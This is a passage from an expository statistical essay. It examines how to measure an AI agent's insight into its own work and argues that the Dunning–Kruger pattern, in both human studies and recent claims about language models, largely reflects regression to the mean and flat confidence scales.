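Suppose the researcher collects 200 successes and 200 failures. If the original agent succeeds 40% of the time, this takes about 500 runs. The reviewing agent passes 138 of the successes and 62 of the failures, which gives 276 right verdicts and a d′ of 0.99. It reports high confidence on 112 of the right verdicts and 30 of the 124 wrong ones, and these proportions are the same for pass and fail verdicts. These rates give a meta-d′ of about 0.71 and an M-ratio of about 0.7.

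The verdict and the confidence rating must be separate reports. If the agent only states a probability that the run succeeded, and the researcher counts everything above 50% as a pass, both d′ and meta-d′ again come from a single scale, and the M-ratio has the same flaw as in Cacioli's withdrawn analysis. If the agent gives a verdict first, it can then rate its confidence using less information than it used for the verdict, or using something it noticed afterwards. The M-ratio is meant to detect such differences.

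The task must also be easy enough to give a stable ratio. The reviews in *Built on Broken Assumptions* would have been too hard, but simpler patches would help. Failed patches can also go wrong in many ways, so their evidence may vary more than that of working patches. As in bug-spotting, the researcher could reduce this problem by showing the agent a working patch and a failed patch for the same bug and asking which one works.

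The M-ratio from this redesign measures how well the agent knows when its review is right, whereas we originally wanted to measure how well it knew whether its work had succeeded. For example, one agent might judge only 55% of runs correctly but have an M-ratio of 1 because it uses all of its weak evidence when rating its confidence. Another might judge 84% correctly and have an M-ratio of 0.5. The second agent is far better at telling successful runs from failed ones, although it is less efficient at judging its own verdicts.

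If the agent is judging its own finished runs, d′ is closer to the original question, because it measures how well the agent tells its successes from its failures. The researcher can also combine the two reports into one scale, from a confident "fail" through an unsure "fail" and an unsure "pass" to a confident "pass". In the example, the area under the ROC curve for this scale is about 0.73. This area also measures sensitivity and does not correct for how good the agent is at fixing bugs.

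An agent that reviews only its finished patch can't use what it noticed while writing it. To measure what the agent knew about its original work, the researcher would have to ask for its verdict at the end of the run, while it still has its full history.

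## Regression to the mean in human self-assessment

The measures described so far all need many runs from one agent, each with its own self-assessment. In the best-known research on human self-assessment, each person instead gave one overall estimate, and researchers compared people of different skill. They found the *Dunning–Kruger pattern*, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most and high scorers least or not at all. Researchers have since looked for this pattern in AI models, but it would appear even if skilled and unskilled people judged their own performance equally well.

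### The 1999 studies

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny thirty jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then estimated their ability to recognise what is funny on a percentile scale, where 50 means exactly average, and their average estimate was 66. The quarter of students with the lowest test scores ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th, while the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low.

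Jokes have no agreed right answers, so the other studies used tests that have them. One used logic questions from a law school admissions guide, and another used grammar questions. The last used ten problems in which students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Students estimated their percentile on the test and how many questions they got right.

| | Logic | Grammar | Card problems |
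|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 45 | 84 | 140 |
| Bottom quarter: actual percentile | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Bottom quarter: estimated percentile | 62 | 61 | 53 |
| Top quarter: actual percentile | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Top quarter: estimated percentile | 68 | 70 | 79 |
| Bottom quarter: right answers | 9.6 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Bottom quarter: estimated right answers | 14.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| Top quarter: right answers | 16.9 of 20 | 16.4 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
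| Top quarter: estimated right answers | 14.0 | 16.9 | Just under 9 |

Kruger and Dunning explain the pattern with a "dual burden". People need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to notice an ungrammatical one, so those who lack it make mistakes and fail to see them. In their account, students in the top quarter underestimate their rank because they judge their own work accurately but assume that their classmates did well too.

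Two follow-up experiments tested this account. Several weeks after the grammar test, the bottom and top quarters came back to grade five classmates' tests. Their grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37 for the bottom quarter and 0.66 for the top quarter. After grading, the top quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom quarter did not lower theirs. In the card study, half the students got about ten minutes of training in logic after the test. Trained students in the bottom quarter then lowered their estimate of how many answers they had right from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

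### How luck and weak insight produce the pattern

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme value on one imperfect measure to be less extreme on another. To see how it affects self-assessment, suppose that a test score X is the sum of skill T and luck, and that a person's self-estimate Y depends on skill:

X = T + error

Y = a + bT + noise

The number b is how much self-estimates rise when skill rises by one point. It is 1 if estimates fully follow skill and 0 if the two are unrelated. Luck and noise are unrelated to skill and to each other. *Score reliability*, or R, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences in skill.

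The slope of Y on X is their covariance divided by the variance of X. X and Y have only skill in common, so their covariance is b times the variance of T, and the slope is b × R. The overestimate is Y − X, and subtracting X lowers the slope by exactly 1:

slope of (Y − X) on X = b × R − 1

With perfect self-knowledge (b = 1) and a reliability of 0.7, the slope is −0.3, so each extra point on the test goes with 0.3 points less overestimation even though everyone knows their own skill. If self-estimates are unrelated to skill (b = 0), the slope is −1.

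On a test with an average score of 60 and a reliability of 0.7, people who scored 40 are 20 points below average, but on average only 14 of those points reflect lower skill, and the other 6 are bad luck. If these people know their skill perfectly, they give an average estimate of 46 and appear to overestimate themselves by 6 points. People who scored 80 had good luck on average, so if they also know their skill perfectly, they appear to underestimate themselves by 6 points.

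This version assumes that people estimate their skill, but Kruger and Dunning also asked them how they had done on the test they had just taken, and someone who guessed luckily may know it. The blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* points out that a student who got 60% of the questions right really did get 60%, so the score has no measurement error. But the pattern can occur without measurement error. If self-estimates rise by c points for each point scored, the overestimate changes by c − 1 points, so it falls whenever c is less than 1.

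### Optimism and the ends of the scale

So far the errors are symmetrical: low scorers overestimate their true scores by as much as high scorers underestimate theirs. But Kruger and Dunning found that the bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as the top quarter, and they argued that regression could not explain this difference.

Regression can explain it once we add the *better-than-average effect*, the tendency of people to rate themselves above average. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of college professors called their work above average, and another in which 42% of engineers put theirs in the top 5%. Most people in a skewed group can be better than the mean, but the average percentile rank must be 50. In the formula, optimism increases a, which raises everyone's estimate by the same amount. The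 table shows how this affects the test described above.

| Average overestimate | People who scored 40 | People who scored 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect self-knowledge | +6 | −6 |
| No self-knowledge | +20 | −20 |
| Perfect self-knowledge, plus 10 points of optimism | +16 | −4 |
| No self-knowledge, plus 10 points of optimism | +30 | −10 |

If people with perfect self-knowledge all add ten points to their self-estimates out of optimism, the errors of low and high scorers show a fourfold asymmetry, even though both groups are equally optimistic and equally well informed.

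The humour study's published figures allow a rough check. On average, the students placed themselves at the 66th percentile. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with their test performance and, based on the reported test statistic, a standard deviation of about 18 points. These figures give a straight line on which estimates rise by about a quarter of a point for each point of actual rank. The line puts the bottom quarter's average estimate at about the 57th percentile, and their actual average was the 58th. It puts the top quarter's at about the 75th, so the bottom quarter would be 44 points too high and the top quarter 12 points too low. The weak insight and optimism of the whole class are therefore enough to explain the bottom quarter's answers.

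The limits of the scale also make low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves, on average. Suppose someone whose true score is 5 out of 100 is equally likely to err by 20 points in either direction. Their estimate is either 25 or, because it cannot go below zero, 0. The average is 12.5, which is 7.5 points too high. For the same reason, the average estimate of someone with a true score of 95 would be 7.5 points too low. When scores crowd against one end, the effect is stronger there. In the card study, the bottom quarter got almost no answers right, so nearly any error in their estimates had to be an overestimate.

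Magnus and Peresetsky argue that these limits explain the whole pattern. They studied 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. In their model, a prediction is the true grade plus random noise, adjusted when it would fall outside the grading scale. The model reproduces the pattern, and they call its fit nearly perfect.

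That fit is less convincing than it sounds. The noise estimated from individual predictions had a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the resulting curve missed the data for high grades. Matching the average curve closely required noise of about 30 points, more than twice the actual spread of the students' errors. The limits of the scale probably matter for people close to them, but the average grade was about 40, where errors of 13 points would rarely reach either end. Ordinary regression to the mean better explains most of the range.

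### The argument over unreliable tests

Krueger and Mueller (2002) published the first criticism, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Krueger is not the Kruger of the Dunning-Kruger effect). They repeated the experiment and found that none of the variables they tested, such as metacognitive skill, explained the link between low scores and overestimation. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, the errors of high and low scorers were no longer asymmetrical.

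Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal that unreliable tests contribute to the pattern but cannot fully explain it. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008), a group that included both, later estimated how unreliable the tests were and found that correcting for it hardly reduced the overestimation. Dunning has cited this result ever since as evidence that regression is not the main cause.

The correction for unreliability could not settle the matter because it sets R to 1 in the formula, which removes the effect of luck but leaves b unchanged. A researcher can also sort people by a separate test, so that luck in the sorting score is unrelated to luck in the score used to measure overestimation. The slope is then (b − 1) × R, where R is the reliability of the sorting test. The table gives the slopes for a reliability of 0.7.

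| Slope of overestimation | Perfect self-knowledge (b = 1) | Weak self-knowledge (b = 0.2) | No self-knowledge (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test sorts people and measures overestimation | −0.30 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| Same test, corrected for unreliability | 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Separate test sorts people | 0 | −0.56 | −0.70 |

If everyone has equally weak self-knowledge, the correction should change the slope only from −0.86 to −0.80, and Ehrlinger and colleagues found a similarly small change. Their result rules out the possibility that people know their skill perfectly and only the test is noisy. It doesn't show that unskilled people know themselves less well than skilled people do, because the formula gives a small change even with the same b for everyone.

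The same reasoning applies to the best design in Dunning's defence. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) describes a study by Feld and colleagues in which economics students estimated their performance on an exam. The researchers sorted the students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam. The pattern weakened somewhat but survived, as we would expect from the table's last row if self-knowledge is generally weak. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, got a similar result with reasoning puzzles. They measured skill on one set of puzzles and overestimation on another, and skill still had a rank correlation of −0.57 with how much people overestimated their standing.

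McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, compare self-assessment and performance to weight and height. We can measure height and weight almost perfectly, yet very tall people are usually less extreme in weight than in height, because the two are imperfectly correlated. Dunning argued in a 2011 review that calling the Dunning-Kruger pattern regression to the mean only relabels it, since we still need to explain why people's estimates correlate so weakly with their performance. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but it would be about people's self-knowledge in general, while the dual burden was supposed to explain a difference between the skilled and the unskilled.

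### Random data and bent lines

Several researchers have reproduced the pattern with simulated data. In 2002, Ackerman, Beier and Bowen generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19. One number in each pair represented knowledge and the other self-reported knowledge. In the bottom quarter by knowledge, average knowledge was 1.22 standard deviations below the mean, but the average self-report was only 0.21 below it. In the top quarter, the average self-report was lower than average knowledge by about as much.

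Nuhfer and colleagues went further and gave each of 1,154 fictional people a random test score and an unrelated, random self-assessment. On average, the bottom quarter ranked at about the 12.5th percentile and rated itself at the 50th, an overestimate of 37.5 points. One of the group describes the simulation in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn’t What You Think It Is*, published in Scientific American.

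These simulations show that the pattern is not evidence of a special deficit in low scorers, but they do not show that people know themselves well. People whose self-assessments are random numbers unrelated to their scores have no self-knowledge, so such data represent the worst case rather than a neutral baseline.

Nuhfer and colleagues base their claim that people judge themselves well on a 25-question test of scientific literacy, in which students rated each of their answers. Only 16.5% of the bottom quarter clearly overestimated their scores, and 3.9% clearly underestimated them. Nuhfer told McGill University that about 5 to 6% of the people in the group's data were really unskilled and unaware of it. Dunning objects that these counts depend on wide categories, such as being more than 20 points overconfident, which hide smaller errors. That seems right, since someone who overestimates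 by 19 points out of 100 would count as a good judge.

A better test looks for something that regression alone would not produce. In the simple model, average self-estimates lie on a straight line, and individual estimates scatter around it equally at every level of skill. If unskilled people have less insight, their estimates might scatter more widely, or the line might flatten at the low end. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski tested for both, using the Glejser test to check whether the scatter changes with skill and a regression with a squared term to detect a bend in the line. According to Magnus and Peresetsky, these tests found much less evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect than the 1999 studies had. A follow-up paper, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), reports that a study using percentile estimates, when tested for a bend, also largely failed to support the effect.

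Neither test is perfect. The limits of the scale can also bend the line, so a positive result could be an artifact. A slight bend is hard to detect in a small sample. Some later studies found a bend, but McIntosh, Claydon and others reviewed them and judged that it affects only a small number of extreme cases.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, built the competing explanations into models of how people estimate their scores. A student who is unsure how a test went can reasonably stay close to what they expected beforehand, and that alone makes estimates regress towards a common value. A second version of the model adds the assumption that low performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. This second version fitted better on logic and grammar tests, in two studies with more than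 3,500 people each.

Dunning takes this as support for the dual burden. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the added assumption improved the fit only slightly, at the extreme ends of the ability range, and that the two versions are indistinguishable when plotted by quarters. Both can be right, since low performers may really be worse at recognising their right answers even if this explains little of the pattern in the famous plot.

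### Sorting by confidence instead of skill

In 1994, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that the same judgments can look overconfident or underconfident depending on which variable the researcher sorts by. Suppose someone answers three sets of a hundred questions, with a 50% chance of getting each question right in the first set, 70% in the second and 90% in the third. In each set, they state the right probability half the time and each of the other two figures a quarter of the time. Their average confidence and their success rate are both 70%, so they have no overall bias.

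Random error in a person's confidence judgments can make the same answers show opposite patterns, depending on how they are sorted. For example, a person might get 90% of the easiest questions right but state an average confidence of 75%, and get 50% of the hardest right but state 65%. They seem underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. When the same answers are sorted by stated confidence, the person is right 75% of the time when they say 90%, and 65% of the time when they say 50%. They now seem overconfident when they are sure and underconfident when they are unsure.

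The first of these results looks just like the *hard–easy effect*, the well-known tendency of people to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Kruger and Dunning saw their own finding as a form of this effect, with unskilled people in place of hard questions. If so, it is open to the same objection, because sorting people by score, like sorting questions by success rate, is sorting by the outcome.

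In a blog post on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends judging predictions by plotting actual results against predicted ones, not the reverse. If we do this roughly for the humour study, using the earlier figures, students who placed themselves at the 90th percentile would rank at about the 65th on average, and those who placed themselves at the 40th would rank at about the 34th. Sorted this way, the most confident students overestimate themselves most, so the same data could be used to blame overestimation on arrogance as easily as on incompetence.

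Difficulty also affects the asymmetry between high and low scorers. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but also to think that others are doing better than them. If the average estimate falls below the average performance, regression predicts that the top scorers will be furthest off. McIntosh and colleagues found this reversal when they asked people to estimate their score on the puzzles instead of their rank. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people estimated 62 on average but achieved 78, and the best performers underestimated themselves more than the worst overestimated themselves. When the same people estimated their rank, the average was 58, above the true average of 50, and the usual asymmetry returned. A special inability of low scorers to judge their own performance would not explain why the asymmetry depends on whether people estimate their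 score or their rank.

### Which claims survive

The debate often conflates three claims about self-assessment. One is that people in general have weak insight into how well they perform. Regression to the mean does not undermine this claim, and weak insight is one cause of regression. In the 1999 studies, correlations between estimates and performance ranged from 0.05 to 0.54. In McIntosh and colleagues' puzzle study, they were 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score. Unreliable tests lower such correlations somewhat, but only very unreliable tests could explain the lowest ones.

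Regression to the mean also doesn't undermine the claim that people overestimate themselves on average, because that comparison doesn't sort people by score. The evidence for the claim depends on what people are asked to estimate. In all four of Kruger and Dunning's studies, the average percentile estimate was well above 50. But their logic students estimated 13.3 right answers on average and got 12.9, a difference that was not significant. The Moscow students, who had a reason to be accurate, predicted slightly lower grades than they got.

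Because of the artifact, the quartile plot would look much the same whether or not unskilled people have less insight than skilled people, so it is not evidence for the claim that they do. The artifact does not refute that claim either. Testing the claim requires a measure of insight for each person, which a single overall estimate cannot provide.

Low scorers' overestimates are also real in a practical sense. Dunning cites a study of over 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average. A supervisor would want to know about such a gap whatever caused it, but the cause affects the remedy. If weak feedback makes everyone's estimates vague, better feedback should help everyone, and there is no reason to treat low scorers as unusually deluded.

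Dunning offers other evidence that does not use the quartile plot. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed, and only three of them realised it before watching a video of their performance. This could show a general tendency to assume one has passed, so to measure insight we would also need to know how many of the 59 who passed thought they had failed. In a survey about vaccines, the people who claimed to know as much as doctors about the causes of autism knew the least and endorsed many myths about it. McIntosh and Della Sala object that the knowledge test may have included some of those myths, in which case the study partly measured the same thing twice.

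### Asking about each answer

Kruger and Dunning's card study included judgments of single answers. After either the training or an unrelated task, students marked each of their ten test answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students averaged 9.3 correct judgments and untrained students averaged 3.5. The top quarter averaged 9.9. Kruger and Dunning treat the number of correct judgments as a measure of metacognitive skill.

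For these groups, the number of answers students graded correctly measures almost only bias. The bottom quarter solved an average of only 0.3 of the ten problems, and its untrained students believed they had solved 6.3. With those averages, students would grade between 3.4 and 4 answers correctly, whichever ones they marked as right. The top quarter made no errors, so their score shows only how many answers they thought were right. Measuring sensitivity requires comparing successes with failures, and neither group had enough of both.

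This also weakens Kruger and Dunning's statistical argument that poor metacognitive skill causes inflated estimates. Among students with few right answers, the measures of metacognitive skill and overestimation are nearly the same. The effect of training is better evidence, since regression does not predict that lessons after a test will change people's estimates of how they did. It shows that people who learn the right method can see their earlier mistakes, but not that lacking the method explains the quartile plot.

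McIntosh and colleagues designed their puzzle study to measure sensitivity properly. Each of 151 current or former university students solved 48 puzzles that measured their skill. They then solved another 90 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each answer. Every puzzle had two possible solutions, so the researchers could calculate d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio.

| Rank correlation with performance (d′) | Estimate | 95% interval |
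|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (meta-d′) | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Efficiency (M-ratio) | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Average confidence, with right and wrong answers weighted equally | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Poor performers were clearly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so in this sense the unskilled do have less insight. But an ideal judge with equally poor evidence would have the same difficulty, and poor performers showed no sign of using their evidence less efficiently. This result is weaker than the first because the M-ratio, which measures that efficiency, is unreliable with so few trials and slightly overcorrects for skill, as Rahnev found. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest advantage for skilled people.

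Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. The weakest gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3, roughly the same as the strongest gave their wrong answers. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that poor performers were appropriately humble. That goes a little beyond the data, because people who barely do better than guessing might still be overconfident at 2.3. To find out, participants would have to state their confidence as probabilities.

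The researchers then estimated how much each factor contributed to the link between low skill and overestimating one's rank. The effect through performance was −0.69, and the effect through the three measures of confidence was +0.15, which slightly opposed the pattern. The performance effect is large partly because performance is one of the two numbers used to calculate overestimation. The confidence effect is more informative because the dual burden predicts a negative value.

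*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 537 British adults answered thirty true-or-false questions about viruses and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. Less knowledgeable people's confidence differed less between their right and wrong answers, but it was also lower overall. The fitted average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.0 at the lowest score, 28%, and 2.7 at the highest score below a perfect one.

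The same paper describes an earlier survey by Claessens and colleagues that shows how far an overall rating can differ from confidence in single answers. More than 2,000 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at around 7 out of 10. Measured by the gap between rating and score, the bottom quarter overestimated itself far more. But when asked how certain they were of each answer, the least knowledgeable people were considerably less certain than the most knowledgeable.

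Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, reached the opposite conclusion about confidence. They gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question English test and asked them to judge each answer. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers, which Coutinho and colleagues see as support for the dual burden. All three studies found that low performers are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but their findings differ on whether low performers are confident.

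The type of task may explain the disagreement. Dunning describes a study that asked how much £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year, get £200, and are quite sure of it. People who consistently apply a wrong rule don't feel uncertain, whereas people who can't see the pattern in a puzzle usually know they are guessing. People half-learn many grammar rules, so an English test could easily produce confident mistakes. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that wrong rules can cause genuine overconfidence, but they regard such cases as exceptions.

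## The same artifact in claims about AI models

Studies of the Dunning–Kruger pattern in AI usually test models instead of people and check whether the least accurate models overestimate their accuracy most. They avoid one weakness of the human studies because a model can answer thousands of questions, so luck hardly affects its score and score reliability is close to 1. But the pattern can also appear with reliable scores if confidence barely rises with accuracy, because overestimation then falls by almost a full point for each extra point of accuracy.

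### Four models with almost the same confidence

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave four models 6,000 questions each, drawn equally from tests of general knowledge, science, common sense and trivia. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Kimi K2 was the least accurate and by far the most overconfident, which Ghosh and Panday call "compelling evidence" for a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect.

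| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence, in points | Overconfidence if every model said 94.8% | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 | +13.9 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 | +19.4 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 | +23.9 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 | +71.5 | 0.104 |

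The fifth column replaces each model's confidence with 94.8%, the average of the four. Confidence that is identical for every model can't reflect differences in their skill, yet the gaps are similar. This column fits the Dunning–Kruger pattern better than the real one, because its overconfidence rises steadily as accuracy falls. In the real data, Claude Haiku was less overconfident than the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro.

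Across the four real models, overconfidence falls by 1.02 points for each extra point of accuracy, almost exactly the 1-point fall that regression gives when confidence is unrelated to skill. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models on six benchmarks and also found that a model's average confidence was a poor guide to its average accuracy. Confidence can also be flat within a single model. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's confidence changed less with task difficulty than people's did, even with a prompting method that made its confidence more responsive.

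Confidence tracked correctness worst in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, where the correlation was not significantly different from zero. This correlation is a rough measure of sensitivity, and Gemini's average confidence of 99.9% on three of the four tests left little variation to correlate with correctness. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that weaker models have less insight into their own correctness. If they did, we would expect confidence to track correctness worst in Kimi K2.

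Kimi K2's accuracy is also hard to believe. Each question in the common-sense test, HellaSwag, offers four possible endings, so guessing would get about 375 of the 1,500 questions right. Kimi K2 got about 99 right (6.6%). A scoring fault, such as a program that could not parse the format of Kimi K2's answers, is a more likely explanation than the test's difficulty. The test's makers filtered it to be hard for language models, which might pull a model below chance, but the other three models scored between 76% and 89%. Each right answer marked wrong would make Kimi K2 look more overconfident. Without Kimi K2, only three models remain, and the least overconfident of them ranks second in accuracy.

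The confidence figures contain an error as well. Ghosh and Panday report that Claude Haiku's ratings had a standard deviation of 41.0, and they take this as a sign that it adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question. But ratings between 0 and 100 with an average of 86.0 can have a standard deviation of at most 34.7, and only if every rating is either 0 or 100. The 16.1 reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also impossible, because the maximum for its ratings is about 7. Either some of the recorded ratings were outside the scale or the calculation was wrong.

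Claude Haiku's confidence was also poorly matched to difficulty across the four tests. Its confidence averaged 74.0% on HellaSwag, where the model answered 82.9% of questions correctly, and 88.2% on trivia, where it answered 45.9% correctly. Ghosh and Panday compare its underconfidence on HellaSwag to the humility of human experts, which is a generous reading because the model was more confident on the test where it did much worse.

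Ghosh and Panday do not discuss regression or any other statistical explanation among their study's limitations. They argue for caution on practical grounds, since a user who accepted Kimi K2's answers at 90% confidence would find only 24% of them correct. If the scoring was right, this is a good reason not to trust the model's stated confidence, whether or not it is called a Dunning–Kruger effect. *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study, was more careful with the name, describing parallels with the effect but acknowledging that it had not firmly established one.

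The same subtraction is also misleading when models grade each other. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared the scores that models gave their own assessments of merchants with the scores that other models gave those assessments. Models with weaker work tended to overrate themselves, and the strongest tended to underrate themselves, as we would expect if self-ratings only loosely followed peer ratings. Whether a model appeared to overrate itself also depended on who else graded it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated itself 0.31 points lower than its peers did but 0.20 points higher than human experts did.

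### Confidence scores without a level

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports the pattern both when comparing different models and when comparing a single model's stronger and weaker languages. GPT-4o, for example, overestimated its performance more in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python.

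They also measured confidence in two ways. For *absolute confidence*, the model gave a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. For *relative confidence*, the model saw two questions at a time and chose the one it felt surer of answering. A chess-style rating system, with the questions as players, then turned these choices into a score for each question. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, and treated the average as the model's estimate of its own performance.

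A relative score can show which questions a model finds easier, but not how many it expects to get right. Suppose one model answers 90% of the questions correctly and another answers 30%, and each knows its own success rate exactly. Every question starts with a rating of 1,000, and the final ratings for both models are spread evenly from 700 to 1,300. After rescaling, both models have an average of 0.5. The stronger model then appears to underestimate itself by 40 percentage points and the weaker one to overestimate itself by 20, because the scaled scores don't include the models' estimates of their overall success rates.

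The researchers noticed that the line for relative confidence crossed the line for actual performance. They suggest that strong models may become underconfident in a way that absolute confidence does not reveal. But rescaling alone could produce this crossing. The average rescaled rating has no fixed connection to accuracy. In real data it need not be exactly 0.5, because it depends on how far the highest and lowest ratings lie from the rest.

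The study's main correlations have a different problem. The text defines overestimation as perceived minus actual performance, but the tables correlate actual performance with "AC - RC", absolute confidence minus relative confidence. That difference is the gap between two measures of confidence and doesn't include actual performance.

The correlation also has the wrong sign for a Dunning–Kruger effect. The effect requires overestimation to fall as performance rises, but the rank correlation is +0.775, so "overestimation" rises with performance. In one passage, the researchers recognize this pattern and conclude that absolute confidence becomes less reliable for better models. Elsewhere, they treat larger positive correlations as a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect, reporting, for instance, that training a model on a single language strengthens the effect because the correlation rises to 0.921.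 If the difference really measured overestimation, this higher correlation would be evidence against the effect.

The paper reports the same three correlations, to three decimal places, and the same p-values for the 37 languages as for the six models. The rank correlation of 0.775 has a reported p-value of about 0.00000002, which is right for 37 data points. With six models, the p-value would be about 0.07, and even a perfect ranking would only bring it down to about 0.003. The row for models is therefore almost certainly a copy of the row for languages. The same three correlations also appear as the baseline in an experiment with eight languages and a different set of problems, and the paper explains none of these matches.

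The apparent finding that models are more overconfident in rarer languages comes from correlating a language's popularity ranking with the model's perceived performance in it. The analysis didn't subtract actual performance, so it could show where models are more confident but not whether that confidence is excessive.

The researchers address the statistical objection by listing three possibilities: people and models share a cognitive cause, their causes are cognitive but different, or the effect is purely statistical. They recommend further work on the first two, but nothing in their results gives a reason to set the third aside. They also suggest a better test, in which models are trained in different ways to see whether skill at a task and skill at judging the work always improve together. That would test the dual burden directly if the measure of judgment did not itself depend on the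 number of right answers.

### A steep slope with two readings

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 yes/no questions by applying rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, so that models would have to reason instead of recalling an answer. They asked five models to answer each question and estimate the probability that their answer was correct. They also gave people ten questions each from a subset of 2,000 and paid them in a way that rewarded honest estimates.

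All five models were overconfident, by 22 to 59 points on the full set, while people were overconfident by 4 points on the subset. This comparison doesn't sort models or people by score, so regression to the mean doesn't affect it. Sun and colleagues also observe that the models' confidence does not reflect the large differences in their accuracy. The same flat confidence produced the pattern in Ghosh and Panday's table.

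Their Dunning–Kruger claim concerns the *confidence gradient*, which is how many points accuracy rises for each one-point rise in stated confidence. The gradient is 1 for a perfectly calibrated agent and 0 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The table gives the results for the shared subset of questions. The last column is the correlation between confidence and correctness, calculated from the share of variance the fitted lines explain.

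| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Standard deviation of confidence, in points | Gradient | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 20 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 4 | 1.49 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 6 | 2.65 | 0.3 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 5 | 2.61 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 62% | 85% | 11 | 1.55 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 62% | 95% | 8 | 0.42 | 0.1 |

When GPT-4o's confidence falls by 10 points, its accuracy falls by about 26, so it becomes more overconfident as it becomes less sure, whereas people become less overconfident. Sun and colleagues call this a stark manifestation of the Dunning–Kruger effect and suggest that a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data. They conclude that the more advanced models show the effect more strongly, because those models' accuracy falls more steeply as their confidence falls.

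A steep gradient can equally mean that a model's confidence is informative but confined to a narrow range. GPT-4o's ratings varied far less than people's. If we stretched its ratings to vary as much as people's and lowered them to match its accuracy, its answers would stay in the same order of confidence, but the gradient would fall from 2.65 to about 0.7. The supposed Dunning–Kruger effect would disappear, even though the ratings would contain no new information about which answers were right.

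Llama 3.2's confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and its gradient was the lowest in the table. On Sun and colleagues' interpretation in the main text, it would have the weakest Dunning–Kruger effect of all, weaker even than people's. In the supplement, they interpret the gradient the opposite way, taking steeper gradients as a sign that the advanced models' confidence is more strongly related to their performance. That is closer to the truth, but the correlation is a better guide because it doesn't depend on how widely a model spreads its ratings.

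By that measure, the confidence of GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 was at least as informative as people's. The comparison is a little unfair to people because it pools answers from over 500 individuals, and differences in their caution probably lower the human correlation.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, for six rounds in total, and got nearly the same answers each time. This rules out random variation between runs as the cause of the results, but it doesn't help decide between the two readings of the gradient. GPT-3.5 got only 35% of the questions right, while guessing would get half. Reversing all its answers would have raised its score to about 65%, so much of its apparent incompetence must come from a systematic error, either in how it handled the questions or in how the researchers scored them.

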